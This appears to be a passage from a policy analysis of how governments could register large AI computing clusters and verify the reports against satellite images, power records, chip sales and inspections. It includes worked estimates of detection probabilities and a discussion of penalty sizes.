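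The detection limit comes from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, and the classifier could not tell whether a building contained accelerators. Until someone does such a search, a reporting duty remains the more promising way to learn about unannounced clusters. Neither method is reliable for clusters that are deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

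### Reports can cover plans and users

Owners can report a building before they clear the land for it, but their plans may be too optimistic to be useful. The head of the Texas utility commission expects that much of the electricity demand in the state's grid connection queue will never materialize.

The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days before the April announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By August the company expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

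Companies have reason to overstate their plans in press releases, which attract customers, and in requests to join the grid connection queue, which may secure scarce power. A confidential report to an AI regulator offers neither benefit. The regulator could also ask for evidence that costs money to produce, such as signed orders for chips, and require companies to correct their reports when plans change. Some reported plans would still fall through, but a regulator can handle that more easily than the appearance of a cluster it didn't know about.

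Requiring owners to name a cluster's users raises a different objection, which is that cloud companies and developers often keep their contracts secret. But the regulator needs only each large user's name and approximate share of the site, not the contract itself. None of the three regimes required this information for every cluster, so reports can cover users but mostly haven't so far. When a developer builds a cluster and keeps it for itself, the owner's name is enough. The owner would have to report again if it later rented out capacity, as SpaceXAI did at the first Colossus.

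### The authority can read the reports and act on them

Only 34 known sites were above the 8-bit threshold in June 2026, so a small office could handle their quarterly reports.

It is much less certain that officials would act. Regulators in Memphis and Mississippi accepted xAI's temporary turbines without permits, and a new president revoked the 2023 order before BIS had finished its rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the large assumption throughout that there is "substantial political will".

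Advocates of reporting can only partly answer the objection that officials may do nothing with the reports. A register could still be useful later, because some of its contents would be very hard to reconstruct. Satellite archives show buildings, but not the chips inside or the companies that used them. A future government could use old reports to help find out where a dangerous model had been trained. In the meantime, journalists, neighbors and courts can use public evidence without waiting for the regulator.

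### False or missing reports will come to light

A self-built cluster has no outside cloud provider whose records could expose a false report. Satellite images and public records could help check the report, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats them as supplements to stronger methods because a determined owner could evade them, for example by building underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility.

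Anyone evading the duty, however, would need help from people who might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation.

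The argument works better for a hidden building than for a false number in a report. Hundreds of employees might know that a site has 100,000 chips, but if the reports are confidential, perhaps only five know that the company declared 80,000, and the others have no reason to suspect anything.

### How the regimes compare with outside estimates

| | 2023 US order and 2024 draft | EU database | US state laws | Outside estimates |
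|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Unknown; BIS expected zero to 15 companies | 35% of estimated data centers in the first round | Varies; 95% of projects answered the Texas audit | About 45% of global AI computing capacity |
| Correctness | No procedure for testing complete answers | About 77% of data centers judged reliable, probably too high a figure | Largely untested | 80% of IT-power estimates within a factor of 1.4 |
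| Timeliness | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months | Yearly, up to 17 months old, no required plans | From before construction in Utah to every six months in Arizona | Can follow construction closely, once someone finds the site |
| Attribution to a user | Not required in cluster reports | Only where the operator is the sole user | Usually not required | Good for self-built clusters, poor for rented ones |
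| Access | Government only | Authorities see sites, the public sees totals | Mostly confidential, but Utah publishes water use by site | Anyone |

The EU's 35 percent is a share of facilities, while Epoch AI's 45 percent is a share of computing capacity, so the two figures do not show that outsiders found more than operators reported under the law. A gigawatt campus and a one-megawatt server room count equally in the EU figure, but the campus counts for far more in Epoch AI's.

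Both results depend on the unit of measurement. The EU's first reports covered only about a fifth of energy consumption. The outside database would probably look much less complete if it were measured by number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the database's 99 sites would be 7 to 30 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the estimate dates from 2023 and includes ordinary data centers. Nobody has measured what share of the clusters above the legal threshold either source covers, which is the figure an overseer would most want.

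### Who could use the answers

Even if a confidential register were complete and accurate, it would help only the people allowed to read it. Researchers, local residents and other governments would still depend on estimates that contain errors.

Bad estimates can be dangerous between rival states. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure to expand the American arsenal. An American register that China could not read would not stop Chinese officials from overestimating American clusters. Sastry and colleagues concede that more transparency could sometimes intensify a race, presumably because a country might learn that it was further behind than it thought.

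Companies prefer secrecy, and some might report less honestly if their reports were made public. But some information is more sensitive than the rest. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns a cluster and declaring how the owner uses it. Declarations of ownership are much less useful to a competitor than declarations of use, which could include a developer's most valuable secrets, its model weights and training code.

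An authority could publish each site's owner, municipality and approximate size, and keep the rest confidential, so that employees could notice an implausible size. For checks between rival governments, Baker and colleagues describe computers that both sides have inspected and secured. These would process detailed records but release only a short answer, such as whether a declaration was consistent with the records. States would still have to build and test such systems before trusting them.

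### Security, cost and clusters abroad

A central list of computing clusters would attract spies and might help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the risk. The comparison is imperfect because a missile silo can survive attacks that would destroy a data center's cooling equipment.

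The locations of the largest sites are already public, so a stolen register would mainly add chip counts, plans and smaller sites. The risk grows if the same file also describes how companies protect their models. BIS would have collected this information under the Federal Register draft, along with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Keeping the cluster register in a separate system would make it less valuable to thieves.

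The paperwork would be little burden for a company with a billion-dollar cluster. Inspections would be a greater burden, because visitors might learn trade secrets from the layout of a data hall. Lowering the threshold would also extend the reporting duty to smaller companies and universities. Sastry and colleagues would limit a chip register to chips or quantities that raise few personal privacy concerns. They compare this to the US rule that businesses must report cash receipts above $10,000, but not every sale.

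The case for a national reporting duty is weakest for clusters abroad. The 2024 draft covered the foreign branches of American companies, but it could not compel Alibaba to report a cluster in China. Satellites can photograph such a site without permission. Aircraft need access to the airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring for less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

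Outside estimates are also harder to make in some of these countries. Permits are not available everywhere, and Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings, which removes another clue to a site's power.

### Checking a report against images

An authority could check a developer's declared IT power for a cluster against an independent estimate from satellite images, but it would have to decide how large a gap between the two figures is suspicious.

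To calculate probabilities from Epoch AI's error range, with 80 percent of estimates within a factor of 1.4, assume that the errors are log-normal and centered on the true value. An estimate of twice the true power is then as likely as an estimate of half. The logarithm of the estimate divided by the true power follows the ordinary bell curve, and its standard deviation is ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.26. (The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the center.)

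The authority decides to flag a site if the estimate is more than 1.4 times the declared power. Take a site with a true IT power of 200 megawatts:

- An honest owner declares 200. The authority flags the site if the estimate exceeds 280, which happens about 10 percent of the time.
- An owner who declares half, or 100, triggers a flag if the estimate exceeds 140. The chance is about 91 percent.
- An owner who declares four-fifths, or 160, triggers a flag only above 224. The chance is about 33 percent.

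The authority can choose a stricter or looser limit, but it cannot avoid the trade-off:

| Flag if the estimate exceeds the declared power by a factor of | Honest sites flagged | Sites declaring four-fifths | Sites declaring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 24% | 56% | 97% |
| 1.4 | 10% | 33% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 50% |

So it is hard to detect a modest lie from images, though they work well for exposing large ones, and a modest lie about a very large site can still conceal a lot. An owner who declared 800 megawatts of a 1,000-megawatt campus would hide enough power for about 95,000 B200s, or nearly five clusters at the old federal threshold.

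A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of the first estimate's errors. By combining two equally good independent estimates, the authority could lower its limit for flagging a site to about 1.27 times the declared figure. It would still flag 10 percent of honest sites but would now catch 47 percent of owners who declared four-fifths of what they had. Repeating the same method each year would help much less, because an analyst who has misidentified the cooling system will probably do so again.

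### Checking a report against power records

The utility's meter provides a check with very different errors. At the typical 1.3 ratio of facility power to IT power, a site with 200 megawatts of IT power needs up to 260 megawatts in total. If the owner declares only 160 megawatts of IT power, the facility should need about 208. A recorded peak of 260 would imply a ratio of 1.63, well above the 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI normally assumes, and the authority would have good reason to ask the owner to explain the difference.

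The owner could keep the peak below 208 megawatts by leaving a fifth of its machines idle, but then it would gain little from hiding them. It would be more practical to supply the extra 52 megawatts from gas turbines on the site. An authority would therefore need readings from every power source, as the EU already requires, not just the utility.

Neither images nor meters can show which chips a cluster uses. An owner could declare its 42 megawatts correctly but claim to have H100s when it had B200s. Its report would understate its computing capacity by more than 40 percent and still pass every power check.

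### What this means for inspections and penalties

Suppose 95 of 100 owners are honest and the other five declare half their power. With a limit of 1.4, the authority would flag about 14 sites, nine or ten of them owned by honest owners. A flag should therefore lead to questions, and a fine should require stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

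An inspection can settle most of these questions quickly. Epoch AI notes that one GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s, so a cluster of 20,000 B200s fills about 278 servers. An inspector could count the servers in a morning and open a few at random to check the chips. Making sure that no other room contained more would take longer. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing a method from nuclear inspectors, who compare a plant with its design documents during construction. The Federation of American Scientists adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show where the owner plans to install racks.

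With only a few dozen sites above the threshold, a regulator could visit every one each year instead of relying on flags. Annual visits would be the best defense against owners who understate their capacity by a fifth, because flags would miss two-thirds of them.

Without routine visits, penalties would have to be large enough to offset the low chance of detection. If a company gained $10 million by declaring only four-fifths of its power, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make the false report unprofitable, even if every flag led to an inspection that proved the report false. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is far too low. Failing to report deserves a separate, heavier penalty, because an owner who files nothing gives the authority no figure to check.

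### Designs that combine declarations with verification

Researchers have proposed tracking the chips as well as the buildings. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of AI chips, which would track each chip from the factory to its owner. They thought it unlikely that a factory would leave some chips out, but suggested that inspectors could check by putting instruments on the production equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of raw materials.

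*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that countries declare their data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to ensure that nobody moved the rest. The paper rates this register as technically feasible in less than a year. Tracking new chips would be easier than finding old ones, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Searches for secret data centers would play a supporting role, though the paper says they may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which is almost exactly the old federal reporting threshold for H100s.

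*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that auditors check the register against factory output, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large users, sometimes during surprise visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the register to the accounts that nuclear operators keep of their material, and describes the register as feasible in the near term.

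A chip register gives the authority a second source of information about a self-built cluster. Suppose Nvidia reports that it sold 150,000 B200s to a developer, and the developer declares 120,000 across three sites. The authority then knows that 30,000 chips are unaccounted for, enough for one and a half clusters at the threshold, even if no fourth site has appeared in satellite images. Some might be in transit or in storage, but the developer would have to show where.

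This check fails where the developer designs its own chips. Google could in principle misstate both how many TPUs it received and how many it installed, and there would be no sale between two companies to check its figures against. The independent record would have to come from the manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which an American or European reporting law might not cover.

A register would also start with a backlog of chips not yet traced to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten note that outsiders have traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a company (the underlying data count H100-equivalents). They expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. Those would be enough for about 20 clusters at the threshold, though they are probably spread among many small buyers.

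Baker and colleagues describe a system that goes beyond counting chips by having owners declare both their clusters and what they ran on them. The authority would check that the declared work was real and followed the rules, that no declared cluster did undeclared work, and that no undeclared cluster existed. They propose six largely independent methods, including security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The technical methods still need a great deal of research, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

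Most of these designs are for treaties between states that distrust each other and might spend billions on evasion. A national regulator has an easier task, because it can order domestic companies to admit inspectors and demand sales records from their suppliers. It could start with a chip register, power readings and yearly visits, and put off the more intrusive technology until it needed to know what each cluster was training.
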